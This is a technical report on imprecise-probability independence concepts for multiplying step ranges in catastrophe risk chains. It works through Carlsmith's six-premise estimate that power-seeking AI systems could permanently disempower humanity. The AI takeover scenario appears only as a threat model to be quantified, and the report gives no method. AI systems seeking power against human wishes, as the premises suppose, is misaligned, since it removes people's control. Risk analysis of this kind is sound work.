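# Independence concepts for credal sets in chained risk estimates

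## Multiplying steps, and sets of probabilities: the background

A chained risk estimate assigns a probability to an event with no past cases to count, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a catastrophe from artificial intelligence. The estimator breaks the event into steps that must all occur, judges how likely each step is, and multiplies. The multiplication is easy when each step has one probability, but harder when the estimator can give only a range for each step, because the range for the whole chain then depends on how the steps relate. Imprecise probability, the branch of probability theory that works with sets of probabilities instead of single numbers, has several definitions of independence, and they do not all give the same range.

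Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 numerical claims about existential hazards, some of which rest on chains of events. To estimate the chance that a flu experiment starts a pandemic, researchers multiplied the probability of a laboratory-acquired infection by the probability of a biosecurity failure. Martin Hellman, an engineer, estimated the risk of nuclear war from a Cuba-style crisis by multiplying the probabilities of four successive events. Estimates can differ widely even when the arithmetic is transparent. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the same simple model as Fouchier for the flu experiments, but their results differed from his by more than seven orders of magnitude.

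### The chain rule

The probability of step B given that step A has occurred is, by definition, the probability of both divided by the probability of A. Rearranging gives

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Treat "A and B" as a single event, apply the definition again with a third step C, and the product gains a factor P(C given A and B). For a chain of n steps this yields

P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × … × P(step n given steps 1 to n−1).

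The chain rule follows from the definition of conditional probability alone, so it holds whether or not the steps influence each other. Independence is needed only to replace a conditional step probability (the probability of a step given that all earlier steps have occurred) with a marginal step probability (its probability without that condition).

An invented example shows how much the replacement can matter. A company tests a product for a fault, and a regulator tests it afterwards. Each misses the fault with marginal probability 0.5. Subtle faults escape both tests, so the regulator misses 0.8 of the faults the company missed and only 0.2 of those the company caught. The regulator's overall miss rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The probability that both miss the fault is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, but multiplying the marginals gives 0.25.

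If the relation is reversed, the regulator looks hardest where the company was careless, and misses 0.2 of the faults that the company missed and 0.8 of the rest. Both marginals stay at 0.5, but the probability of a double miss falls to 0.1. Couso and Miranda (2018), in *Introduction to imprecise probabilities*, give the extreme case of a roulette wheel whose second spin depends on the first in some unknown way. Red has probability exactly 0.5 on each spin, but two reds in a row can have any probability from 0 to 0.5.

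### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) used a chain of six premises to estimate the probability that AI systems seeking power against human wishes cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Each probability after the first is conditional on all the premises before it.

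| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, act on plans, and understand what gaining power over people would involve | 0.65 | 0.650 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 0.520 |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 0.208 |
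| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with damage above roughly $1 trillion | 0.65 | 0.135 |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.051 |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith thought he might add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit all six premises. In a May 2022 note, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without giving new figures for the separate premises. Both totals are more than four years old and now of historical interest, but the original estimate is still useful as an example of a chain with every step shown.

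A step's probability can depend heavily on what the estimator takes as already settled. Carlsmith remarks that the probability of premise 4 "goes up a lot" once premises 2 and 3 hold, because developers are then probably building systems that are both misaligned and tempting to use. In his appendix, he compresses the argument into three premises, leaving out the one about incentives, and gives premise 3 a probability of 0.35 instead of 0.40, because a flawed system is less likely to look worth deploying without strong incentives. If 0.35 is the average over worlds with strong incentives (80% of worlds, where the probability is 0.40) and worlds without them (the other 20%), the probability in worlds without strong incentives must be 0.15. Carlsmith doesn't state that number, and he holds all his figures loosely.

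Estimators may not adjust a premise's probability enough when they condition on the earlier premises. Carlsmith warns that people find it hard to imagine really updating on those premises, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. In a chain like this, someone who gives something close to the marginal probability instead of the conditional one will get too low a product. He also notes that an estimator who is reluctant to give any premise a very high probability will lower the total just by adding premises, and he refers to Eliezer Yudkowsky's "multiple stage fallacy" for errors of this sort. He replies that a short argument has the opposite weakness, since it can hide how many things have to go wrong together. Both worries concern the numbers people put into the chain rule, not the rule itself.

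### Ranges, and the sets behind them

Carlsmith's central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were salient. When he used low-end and high-end values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Six steps can produce this range without extreme values, since their product is 40% if their geometric mean is about 0.86 and 1% if it is about 0.46.

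For steps like these, a range is often more honest than a single number. In *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, Enrique Miranda distinguishes two sources of imprecision. Sometimes the evidence is too scarce to settle the matter, or pieces of evidence or beliefs conflict. Sometimes a person has a view but cannot put an exact figure on it. Estimates for the steps of an AI catastrophe are prone to both problems, and disagreement among experts adds to them. If one expert puts a step at 0.3 and another at 0.7, reporting 0.5 hides the disagreement and may match nobody's opinion.

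Formally, such a range comes from a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that are all admissible given the evidence. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Couso, Moral and Walley (1999), in *Examples of Independence for Imprecise Probabilities*, use an urn of ten balls, of which five are red, two are white and three are either red or white, but it is not known which. The urn may hold five, six, seven or eight red balls, so a ball drawn at random is red with probability 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, and otherwise white. The lower and upper probabilities are therefore 0.5 and 0.8 for red, and 0.2 and 0.5 for white. The upper probability of an event always equals one minus the lower probability that the event does not occur.

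The convex hull of a set of distributions contains its members and all their weighted averages. For the urn, the hull of the four distributions gives every probability of red from 0.5 to 0.8. This includes 0.55, the even average of 0.5 and 0.6, although no urn of ten balls can have that probability. Taking the hull never changes a lower or upper probability, because an average cannot fall outside the range of the values averaged. That is one reason why writers on the subject usually work with convex sets. A convex set is also easy to describe, because its extreme points (the members that are not averages of other members) determine all the rest. For the urn, these are the distributions with 0.5 and 0.8 for red.

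With only two outcomes, the interval and the convex credal set contain the same information. This is no longer true with several steps. Two steps that may each occur or fail have four joint outcomes, and many different sets of distributions over those outcomes produce the same interval for each step.

A credal set can also be read in two ways, and *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (2013) includes both. On the "sensitivity analysis" reading, one distribution in the set is correct and nobody knows which. This fits the urn well, since the urn has a definite composition. On the other reading, the set itself represents a person's uncertainty, and there need not be a correct distribution. Miranda explains this reading in terms of betting. The lower probability of red is the highest price at which the person is willing to buy a ticket that pays 1 if the ball is red, and the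 upper probability is the lowest price at which they will sell one. At prices between 0.5 and 0.8, they need not do either. It is debatable whether "alignment turns out to be hard" has a correct but unknown probability, as a draw from an urn does, and some notions of independence depend on the answer more than others do.

### Two questions inside "are the steps independent?"

The question of whether the steps of a chain are independent may be about dependence of events, where the occurrence of one step makes another more likely. It may also be about linkage of unknown probabilities, where a high value for one unknown probability goes with a high value for another, so an estimator who has set one step too low has probably set the other too low as well. Dependence and linkage can each be present without the other, as two pairs of urns show.

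Two urns each hold five red balls numbered 1 to 5 and five white balls numbered 6 to 10. Someone picks one random number from 1 to 10 and takes the ball with that number from each urn. (Couso and colleagues use a shared number like this, though their urns also contain balls of unknown colour.) Each draw gives red with probability exactly 0.5, but the colours always match, so the probability of two reds is 0.5, not the 0.25 it would be if the draws were independent. The draws are completely dependent, and this can't be due to a link between unknown probabilities, because both probabilities are known.

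In the other pair, also from Couso and colleagues, the first urn is the one above, with three unknown balls. The second has three red balls, three white and four unknown. All seven unknown balls have the same colour, and the two draws are physically separate. If the unknown balls are red, the probability of drawing red is 0.8 from the first urn and 0.7 from the second. Otherwise it is 0.5 and 0.3. In either case, the colour of the first ball drawn has no effect on the second draw, but a high probability of red in one urn guarantees a high probability of red in the other.

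Whether two draws influence each other is easily confused with whether their probabilities are linked, because averaging over linked probabilities makes the draws dependent. Couso and Miranda give a pair of distributions for two draws. Each draw gives red with probability 0.1 under one distribution and 0.9 under the other. The draws are stochastically independent under both, meaning that the joint probabilities are products of the marginal ones, so the probability of two reds is 0.01 or 0.81. An estimator who thinks the two cases equally likely and wants a single number will average them, getting 0.41 for two reds and 0.5 for red on each draw. The probability of red on the second draw after red on the first is then 0.41/0.5 = 0.82, because a red first ball is evidence for the second case. An estimator who keeps the credal set can record both that the draws do not influence each other and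 that their probabilities rise and fall together.

Carlsmith's chain deals with dependence of events, at least in principle, because his probabilities are conditional, but it leaves open the linkage between errors in his estimates. If building safe systems is harder than he thought in 2021, his 0.40 for premise 3 is too low, and his 0.65 for premise 4 and 0.40 for premise 5 may well be too low for the same reason. He noticed something close to this in his sensitivity tests. Drawing the premises' probabilities at random from distributions narrowed the range of 1% to 40% somewhat, but he noted that it missed "certain sorts of correlations". If the draws for different premises are separate, all six are unlikely to come out high at once, but correcting one mistaken belief about alignment could raise several of them together.

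### From separate ranges to a joint set

To get a range for the whole chain, the estimator needs a joint credal set, which is a set of distributions over the combined outcomes of all the steps. The separate ranges for the steps do not determine this set. Couso and colleagues give a general recipe for building it from the marginal set for each step and a judgement about how the steps relate. Usually many joint sets have those marginals and satisfy that judgement, and the recipe takes the largest. Any smaller set would exclude distributions that are consistent with both the ranges and the judgement, and so add information that nobody supplied. The lower and upper probabilities of the catastrophe are then the smallest and largest probabilities of "all steps occur" in the joint set.

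The linked urns show how much a joint probability can depend on the judgement. If the estimator knows that the draws are separate and that the unknown balls share a colour, the largest joint set consists of two product distributions and their averages. The probability that the first ball is white and the second red is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 under one product distribution and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 under the other. If the estimator knows that the draws are separate but knows of no link between the urns, they must allow every combination of contents, and the range widens to between 0.06 and 0.35. The marginal ranges are the same in both cases.

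Couso, Moral and Walley (2000), in *A survey of concepts of independence for imprecise probabilities*, compare six such judgements, including unknown interaction (no assumption about how the steps relate), epistemic irrelevance (learning the outcome of one step doesn't change the range for another) and strong independence (separate random mechanisms, with no known link between their probabilities). A stronger judgement shrinks the joint set, so the range for the catastrophe narrows or stays the same. An estimator who assumes too much may therefore get a narrow range that leaves out the right answer, and assuming too little gives a range wider than the evidence requires.

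Couso and colleagues' recipe starts from marginal sets, but Carlsmith's six figures are conditional step probabilities. If an estimator widens each figure into a range, the chain rule already accounts for dependence between the events. The estimator still has to judge linkage, meaning which combinations of high and low values can occur together.

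## Unknown interaction: each step known, their relation unknown

Unknown interaction applies when an estimator has a range for each step but no information about how the steps relate. The joint credal set contains every joint distribution whose marginals lie in the given sets. Couso and colleagues build it from a property they call independence of the marginal sets, which means that any marginal distribution for one step can go with any marginal distribution for the other. An estimator who learned the exact probability of one step would therefore learn nothing about the probability of the other. Unknown interaction gives the largest joint set with this property. In betting terms, the estimator has named prices for tickets that depend on a single step and has made no judgement about tickets that depend on both.

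The example uses the same two urns as before, with a probability of red between 0.5 and 0.8 for the first and between 0.3 and 0.7 for the second, but without the rule that all the unknown balls share a colour. Someone draws one ball from each urn by a procedure that may connect the draws, such as using the same random number to pick both balls. When the draws are connected this way and each urn has five red balls, the colours always match if the red balls have the same numbers in both urns. If the red balls are numbers 1 to 5 in one urn and 6 to 10 in the other, the colours never match. The joint set contains both distributions, so the probability of a match can be anything from 0 to 1.

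The set also contains less extreme distributions. In an exercise, Couso and Miranda give probabilities of 0.2 for two reds, 0.4 for red then white, 0.3 for white then red and 0.1 for two whites, and ask for a draw that produces them. One answer is to make balls 1 to 6 red in the first urn and balls 1, 2, 7, 8 and 9 red in the second, then draw the same-numbered ball from each. Red then has probability 0.6 in the first draw and 0.5 in the second, and two reds have probability 0.2, whereas independent draws would give 0.3.

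Unknown interaction doesn't generalise stochastic independence, although writers list it among the independence concepts. Unlike the other concepts in this report, it doesn't reduce to the ordinary product when every marginal is a single exact number, as in the example of the roulette wheel with two linked spins.

### The bounds for two steps

Let the marginal probabilities of steps A and B be a and b. Both steps together cannot be more probable than either one alone, so P(A and B) is at most the smaller of a and b. For the other end, the probability that at least one of the steps occurs is a + b − P(A and B). This cannot exceed 1, so P(A and B) is at least a + b − 1, and of course at least 0. Hence

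max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b).

George Boole knew these limits in 1854, and Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that nobody can tighten them without information about the dependence. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, gives the history and the proof.

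We can use a pointer spinning on a dial to illustrate which kind of dependence gives each bound on the joint probability. Let A occur when the pointer stops in an arc covering a fraction a of the dial, and B when it stops in an arc covering a fraction b. Moving the arcs changes the dependence but not the marginals. If the shorter arc lies inside the longer one, the less probable step never occurs without the other, and the joint probability is min(a, b). Ferson and colleagues call this perfect dependence. If the arcs overlap as little as possible, the joint probability is max(0, a + b − 1), which they call opposite dependence. Both steps can still occur under opposite dependence, so it is not always mutual exclusion. For example, arcs covering 0.7 and 0.8 of the dial must share at least 0.5 of it.

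When a and b are known only as ranges, from l₁ to u₁ and from l₂ to u₂, both limits can only rise or stay the same as a and b rise. The smallest joint probability therefore comes from the lower ends and the largest from the upper ends:

from max(0, l₁ + l₂ − 1) to min(u₁, u₂).

For two red balls this gives a range from 0 to 0.7, so the product interval, 0.15 to 0.56, is too narrow at both ends if the draws may be connected. The probability is 0.7 when the urns hold eight and seven red balls and every number that is red in the second urn is also red in the first. It is 0 when, for instance, the urns hold five and three red balls and no number is red in both. For a white ball followed by a red one, the range is 0 to 0.5, compared with 0.06 to 0.35 when the draws are separate.

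### Longer chains

For more than two steps it is easier to count failures. If step i has probability aᵢ, it fails with probability 1 − aᵢ. The probability that at least one step fails is no more than the sum of the separate failure probabilities, so the probability that all n steps occur is at least 1 minus that sum. Rearranged, and with lower ends in place of exact values, the lower bound is

max(0, l₁ + l₂ + … + lₙ − (n − 1)),

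and the upper bound is the smallest of the upper ends. Both are exact. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, note that the sum of the probabilities, capped at 1, is the largest probability that at least one of several events can have under any dependence. Applied to failures, this means that some joint distribution attains the lower bound. On the dial, the failure arcs lie end to end without overlapping, and once they cover the whole dial there is no position left at which every step occurs. The upper bound again comes from nested arcs.

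The lower bound is above 0 only if the lower ends average more than 1 − 1/n. The table shows this threshold. It also shows the range under unknown interaction and the product of the marginals for a chain in which every step has a known marginal probability of 0.9.

| Steps | Lower ends must average more than | Range if each step has probability 0.9 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.81 |
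| 3 | 0.67 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.40 to 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0 to 0.90 | 0.35 |

With six steps, the lower ends must average more than 5/6 for the chain's lower bound to be above 0. Six steps at 0.8 each, a probability most people would call likely, give a lower bound of 0.

Under unknown interaction, the upper bound on a chain's probability is the smallest upper probability among its steps. Adding a step lowers this bound only if the new step's upper probability is below all the others, so an estimator can't make a catastrophe look remote just by splitting the scenario into more steps. Under multiplication, by contrast, any added step with a probability below 1 lowers the total. A single step with an upper probability of 1% still caps the whole chain at 1%, without any assumption of independence.

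Unknown interaction applies to chains whose steps have been judged separately, without assuming that the earlier steps have occurred. Carlsmith's six figures are conditional probabilities, so by the chain rule every joint distribution that has them gives the same product, about 0.05. If they were marginal probabilities, unknown interaction would give a range from 0 to 0.40, because their sum is 3.85, which is less than 5, and the smallest is 0.40. (His high-end values also gave about 40%, but that is a coincidence.) The figures cannot all be marginals, however. His 0.95 for premise 6 is the probability that a permanent disempowerment of humanity is an existential catastrophe, given that it happens. As a marginal, it would mean a 95% chance that such a disempowerment happens and is a catastrophe, while premise 5 would put the chance of the disempowerment itself at 40%, and no joint distribution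 fits both.

### Knowing a little about the dependence

An estimator often knows the direction of the dependence but not its strength. If one step cannot make the other less likely, P(A and B) is at least ab, and the range becomes l₁l₂ to min(u₁, u₂). Ferson and colleagues credit this refinement to Robert Williamson, and their example is a system whose components share a manufacturer and a repair history. For two red balls, the refinement raises the lower end of the range from 0 to 0.15, which is also the lower end of the product interval, and leaves the upper end at 0.7. If the dependence cannot be positive, the range is 0 to 0.56.

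A chain of three or more steps needs a stronger condition than non-negative dependence between each pair of steps. For example, a chain about two fair coin tosses could have the steps "the first lands heads", "the second lands heads" and "the two coins differ". Each step has probability 0.5 and every pair is independent, yet all three can never occur together. The stronger condition is that each step is at least as probable given all the earlier steps as it is without them. Every factor in the chain rule is then at least as large as the corresponding marginal, so the probability of the chain is at least the product of the lower ends. Multiplying marginals in such a chain gives the lowest value that the marginals allow.

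Assuming a direction for the dependence also needs justification. In the earlier example, a company and a regulator tested a product, and each missed the fault with probability 0.5. If nothing is known about the dependence, the probability that both miss it lies between 0 and 0.5. Assuming non-negative dependence raises the lower bound to 0.25. The narrower interval contains the true probability if that is 0.4 because subtle faults escape both tests, but not if it is 0.1 because the regulator looks hardest where the company was careless. Anyone assuming non-negative dependence has to rule out the second case.

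Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, let the estimator give a range for the correlation between two events. If each event scores 1 when it occurs and 0 when it doesn't, the correlation r between the scores determines the joint probability:

P(A and B) = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

The probabilities of two events limit their possible correlation r. If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, for example, r must lie between −0.327 and 0.763, so Miralles-Dolz and colleagues limit the result to the Boole-Fréchet bounds. In their example, one event has a probability between 0.2 and 0.3, the other between 0.45 and 0.5, and the correlation is between −0.2 and 0.4. The joint probability then lies between 0.050 and 0.242, compared with 0.09 to 0.15 for the product interval and 0 to 0.3 under unknown interaction. For the urns, a correlation between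 0 and 0.3 puts the probability of two reds between 0.15 and about 0.61. It is hard to justify a range for the correlation when the events have never happened.

Knowing that the steps are pairwise independent raises the lower end of the chain's range only a little. Ramachandra and Natarajan derive the exact upper bound on the probability that at least one of several pairwise independent events occurs. If the six steps at 0.9 are pairwise independent, applying that bound to their failures raises the lower end from 0.40 to 0.45, whereas full independence gives 0.53. Knowledge about larger groups of steps narrows the range further. *Improved Bounds on the Probability of a Union* (Adler and Karp, 2025) derives bounds that apply when the joint probability of every group up to a certain size is known, but few estimators of catastrophic risk have that much information.

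### When to use it, and whether it is too wide

Unknown interaction is the right model when the estimator has information about each step separately but none about how the steps are related. This can happen when different specialists judge different steps and nobody has asked about the relation, or when the figures come from separate failure records. The model also suits cases where a known reason for independence may no longer hold. Ferson and colleagues point out that components designed to work independently may stop doing so in a fire, and that a single cause, such as flooding or contamination, can disable several at once.

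An obvious objection is that the range is too wide to use. For a long chain of steps with middling probabilities, the estimator learns only that the whole chain is no more probable than its least probable step. Williamson accepted that such bounds can quickly become loose, but took this to show "the danger, even in simple problems, of assuming independence". Ferson and colleagues go further, arguing that estimators should assume nothing about dependence by default and should justify any narrower range with evidence.

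Their main example is a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, for a tank that can rupture while a pump is filling it. The tank ruptures in about 3.5 of every 100,000 uses if failures are independent, and in 3 to 14 if nothing is assumed about dependence. Most of the increase comes from one place in the tree, where a pressure switch and at least one of three other components must fail together. By their figures, this would happen about once in 62.5 million uses under independence, but could happen as often as once in 10,000 without any assumption. An engineer can use this wide range to decide which dependence to investigate first. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues repeated the exercise with a range for each component, and got 2.95 to 4.05 ruptures per 100,000 uses under independence and 2.5 to 19.05 under unknown dependence. A safety limit of 10 per 100,000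 is above the first range but inside the second, so the tank's approval would depend on assuming independence.

In *Probabilistic Arithmetic*, Williamson extended the bounds for unknown interaction from single events to whole distributions and proposed using them to show how far a result depends on assuming independence. Downs and Williamson (1990) describe numerical methods for calculating them in *Probabilistic arithmetic. I*. The bounds work well as a test of an existing estimate, but they are usually too weak to serve as the final estimate for a chain of six or more uncertain steps. An estimator who has thought about such a chain nearly always knows something about how its steps relate, and assuming unknown interaction discards that knowledge.

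Under unknown interaction, learning the outcome of one step can also widen the range for the next. Before the draws, the second ball is red with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. Once the first ball turns out to be red, the range for the second becomes 0 to 1, because the joint set includes distributions in which the colours always match and others in which they never do. The same happens if the first ball is white. Couso and colleagues call this dilation. In a chain of risks, an estimator who learned that the first step had occurred would have to give up their estimate for the second. Many would keep the range from 0.3 to 0.7 instead, but that is a judgement about how the steps relate, and it excludes many of the distributions that unknown interaction allows.

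## Epistemic irrelevance: when one outcome does not change the range for the next

Suppose an estimator gives the second ball a probability of red between 0.3 and 0.7, and keeps that range after seeing the first ball. Couso and colleagues call this judgement epistemic irrelevance. It is "epistemic" because it concerns the estimator's own uncertainty, not whether the two draws are physically separate.

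Let K₁ be the credal set for the first variable, K₂ the credal set for the second, and K a joint credal set with these marginals. For each outcome of the first variable, Bayes' rule turns the distributions in K into a set of conditional distributions for the second. The first variable is epistemically irrelevant to the second if this set equals K₂ for every outcome. The definition compares whole sets, so the variables can still be dependent under a single distribution in K. For example, suppose the variables are the colors of two balls, and K₂ allows any probability of red from 0.3 to 0.7. One distribution in K may give the second ball a 0.7 probability of red after a red ball and 0.3 after a white one, as long as the distributions in K together cover the full range after either color. If the estimator has one exact probability for each variable, every set has a single member and irrelevance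 becomes stochastic independence.

Peter Walley, one of Couso's co-authors, reads the definition in terms of bets. The first variable is irrelevant to the second if a person would accept the same bets on the second before and after learning the first outcome. *Irrelevant and Independent Natural Extension for Sets of Desirable Gambles* (de Cooman and Miranda, 2012) turns this into a condition that a person can check in advance. They accept a bet on the second ball exactly when they would also accept two versions of it, one refunded if the first ball is white and the other refunded if it is red. For a ticket that pays 1 if the second ball is red, someone who judges the first ball irrelevant would pay up to 0.3 with either refund clause. Under unknown interaction, they would pay up to 0.3 for the plain ticket and nothing for a ticket with a refund clause.

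### Three urns

Couso and colleagues call the largest joint set that fits the marginal sets and a judgement of irrelevance the irrelevant natural extension. To build a member of it, choose a distribution from K₁ for the first variable. Then, for each outcome of the first variable, choose a distribution from K₂ for the second. The choices after different outcomes need not match. Multiplying gives the joint distribution:

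P(first is x and second is y) = P₁(x) × P₂(y given x).

The irrelevant natural extension contains every distribution that one can build this way, and no others.

Two draws from three urns work like this construction. The first urn is the familiar one, which gives red with probability 0.5 to 0.8. The second and third urns each hold three red balls, three white balls and four of unknown colour, so each gives red with probability 0.3 to 0.7, but their contents may differ. If the ball drawn from the first urn is red, the next ball comes from the second urn, and if it is white, from the third. An observer who sees the first ball knows which urn comes next but has the same information about both, so their range for red on the next draw stays at 0.3 to 0.7.

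Suppose that the first urn holds eight red balls, the second seven and the third three. The probabilities are then 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for two reds, 0.24 for red then white, 0.06 for white then red and 0.14 for two whites. This distribution does not factorise, because the second ball is red with probability 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62 overall, and independent draws with the same marginals would give two reds a probability of about 0.50. The physical chance of red on the second draw is 0.7 after a red ball and 0.3 after a white one, but the observer's range for that draw is the same in both cases.

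The joint set has eight extreme points, one for each way of putting the three urns at the ends of their ranges. The draws are stochastically independent in the four where the second and third urns match, and dependent in the four where they differ. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) shows more generally that one cannot always read such a set as a collection of candidate models, each with independent variables, of which one is correct. Requiring the same choice after every outcome of the first variable removes the dependent extreme points and gives strong independence.

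### Looking back from the second ball

Irrelevance in one direction doesn't guarantee it in the other. With eight, seven and three red balls in the urns, seeing a red second ball raises the probability that the first was red from 0.8 to 0.56/0.62 = 28/31, or about 0.90. With five, three and seven, it lowers that probability from 0.5 to 0.15/0.50 = 0.3. The observer doesn't know which contents the urns have, so their range for the first ball widens from between 0.5 and 0.8 to between 0.3 and about 0.90. A white second ball widens it to the same range. This is dilation again, but it occurs only when the observer reasons from the second ball to the first.

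The asymmetry arises because the construction limits only the probability of the first ball and the probability of the second ball given the first. The probability of the first given the second follows from these by Bayes' rule and can fall outside K₁.

### Epistemic independence

Two variables are epistemically independent if learning either one would not change the estimator's range for the other. Couso and colleagues call the largest joint set consistent with this judgement the independent natural extension. It is the intersection of two irrelevant natural extensions, one for each direction. In every member of the set, the probability that the second ball is red is between 0.3 and 0.7 given either colour of the first, and the probability that the first is red is between 0.5 and 0.8 given either colour of the second.

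The distribution (0.56, 0.24, 0.06, 0.14) fails the second condition, because it makes the probability of a red first ball 0.90 given a red second ball. Some dependence is still possible, though. Matching colours are most probable when the probability of a red second ball given a red first ball is 0.7, its upper limit, and the probability of a red first ball is 0.8 given a red second ball and 0.5 given a white one. Two reds are then 7/3 times as probable as red then white and four times as probable as white then red, while red then white is as probable as two whites. The four probabilities are therefore in the proportions 28 : 12 : 7 : 12, which gives (28/59, 12/59, 7/59, 12/59). This distribution is an extreme point of the set, and it does not factorise either.

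The table compares these two distributions with separate draws from urns holding eight and seven red balls. It lists the joint probabilities in the order red-red, red-white, white-red, white-white.

| Joint distribution | Second red, after first red | Second red, after first white | First red, after second red | First red, after second white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted range | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
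| 0.56, 0.24, 0.14, 0.06 (separate draws) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 28/59, 12/59, 7/59, 12/59 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.56, 0.24, 0.06, 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

Wider ranges allow more dependence. In *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance*, De Bock (2017) considers two coins, each with a probability of heads between 1/4 and 3/4. In one joint distribution in their independent natural extension, each coin has a 1/2 probability of heads, but the probability of heads on one is 1/4 after heads on the other and 3/4 after tails. De Bock describes irrelevance as a form of "almost" stochastic independence, and recommends it where people assume exact independence only to simplify the mathematics.

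### What the judgement means in a chain of risks

In a chain of risks, irrelevance means that if the estimator learned that step one had happened, their range for step two would not change. The true chance of step two may still change, provided it stays inside the range. In the earlier example, once the company has missed the fault, the regulator misses it with probability 0.8 in one version and 0.2 in the other. An estimator who doesn't know which version is true can give the regulator a range of 0.2 to 0.8, and has no reason to change it on learning that the company missed the fault. The range for a double miss is then 0.1 to 0.4, and its ends are the correct probabilities in the two versions.

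Suppose instead that the estimator knows from past records that the regulator misses exactly half of all faults. If they now judge the company's result irrelevant, they must put the regulator's miss rate at 0.5 after a company miss too. That gives 0.25 for a double miss, which is wrong in both cases. The judgement therefore allows only as much dependence as fits within the range. A range of 0.45 to 0.55 for how often a step happens overall may be too narrow to cover how often it happens after the earlier steps have occurred. The estimator has to work out what range they would give if those steps had occurred, and compare it with the overall range. Carlsmith's chain would fail this test, since he thought premise 4 much more probable once premises 2 and 3 held.

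With more than two steps, the estimator has to consider the earlier steps together. In the example of two fair coins above, learning one result does not change the probability that the coins differ, but learning both shows whether they do. *Epistemic Irrelevance in Credal Nets* (de Cooman, Hermans and colleagues, 2010) therefore defines several variables as epistemically independent when learning the values of any group of them leaves beliefs about every other group unchanged.

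Many risk chains have steps that cannot happen without the earlier ones. For example, AI systems cannot permanently disempower humanity by seeking power if none of them ever seeks power. If the later step occurs, the earlier one must have occurred, and if the earlier one fails, the later one is impossible. Irrelevance then fails in both directions, and Couso and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every combination of outcomes is possible. Estimating the probability of the catastrophe requires only a range for each step given that all the earlier steps occurred, because what happens after a failure does not affect that probability.

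### Time order

An event tree, a diagram that branches wherever more than one thing can happen next, can represent a chain with such steps. In the talk *Imprecise probabilities and some aspects of their connection with GTP* (game-theoretic probability), de Cooman (2010) has a forecaster attach a separate credal set to each branching point, covering only what happens next. If all the branching points at one stage have the same set, the earlier outcomes are irrelevant to that stage. The sets can also differ, and a branch can end when a step fails.

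The forecaster conditions only on having reached a given point in the tree, which is also what an observer learns as events unfold. The forecaster never has to infer anything about the first step from the second, so a concept that works only forwards in time is enough. The dilation in the other direction matters only if someone wants to reason backwards.

De Cooman calculates ranges backward from the end of the tree. In a chain whose three steps have conditional ranges of 0.5 to 0.8, 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.4, the catastrophe has a probability between 0.2 and 0.4 once the first two steps have occurred. When only the first has occurred, the lower end is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and the upper end is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. Before the chain begins, the range is 0.03 to 0.224. De Cooman shows that the lower end calculated this way is always the lowest value among all the trees with exact probabilities that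 fit the local sets. Those trees include every combination of choices at the branching points, so the calculation uses no information about links between branching points.

De Bock defends the asymmetry on similar grounds. His example is a chain in which smoking affects lung cancer, which in turn affects the result of a medical test. Most people would draw the arrows in that order and feel that reversing them changed the meaning. Reversing the chain changes the independence assumptions under epistemic irrelevance, but not in an ordinary Bayesian network, which is a diagram of this kind with exact probabilities. De Bock also agrees with the statistician Philip Dawid that irrelevance in one direction gives no obvious reason to assume it in the other.

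### Existence, factorisation and larger networks

De Cooman and Miranda prove that the independent natural extension exists for any finite number of variables with finitely many values. This needs proof because irrelevance judgements can conflict, in which case no joint set satisfies them all. If they conflicted here, some combination of acceptable bets could never yield a gain. But for each variable there is an ordinary probability distribution under which the bets on that variable have a positive expected gain. Under the product of these distributions, the combined bet also has a positive expected gain, so it can yield a gain.

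Working with bets also helps when the lower end of a step's probability range is 0, as it often is for speculative risks. Some distributions in the credal set then give the step probability 0, and Bayes' rule would have to divide by zero to find the probability of the next step given this one. A person who thinks step one may be impossible can still say which bets they would accept on step two, with a refund if step one fails. Couso and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. De Bock solves the problem by treating conditional probabilities as basic quantities that do not have to come from Bayes' rule.

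de Cooman and colleagues also report that the independent natural extension factorises. The lower probability that several events all occur, one for each variable, is the product of their lower probabilities, and the same holds for the upper ones. For two steps, the reason is visible in the chain rule, where each factor can reach either end of its range whatever the other does. One-way irrelevance is enough for this, so the product interval is exact for two steps even though many of the distributions behind it are dependent. Estimators can also build the set in stages, combining the steps in any grouping, and adding a step leaves the joint set for the others as it was.

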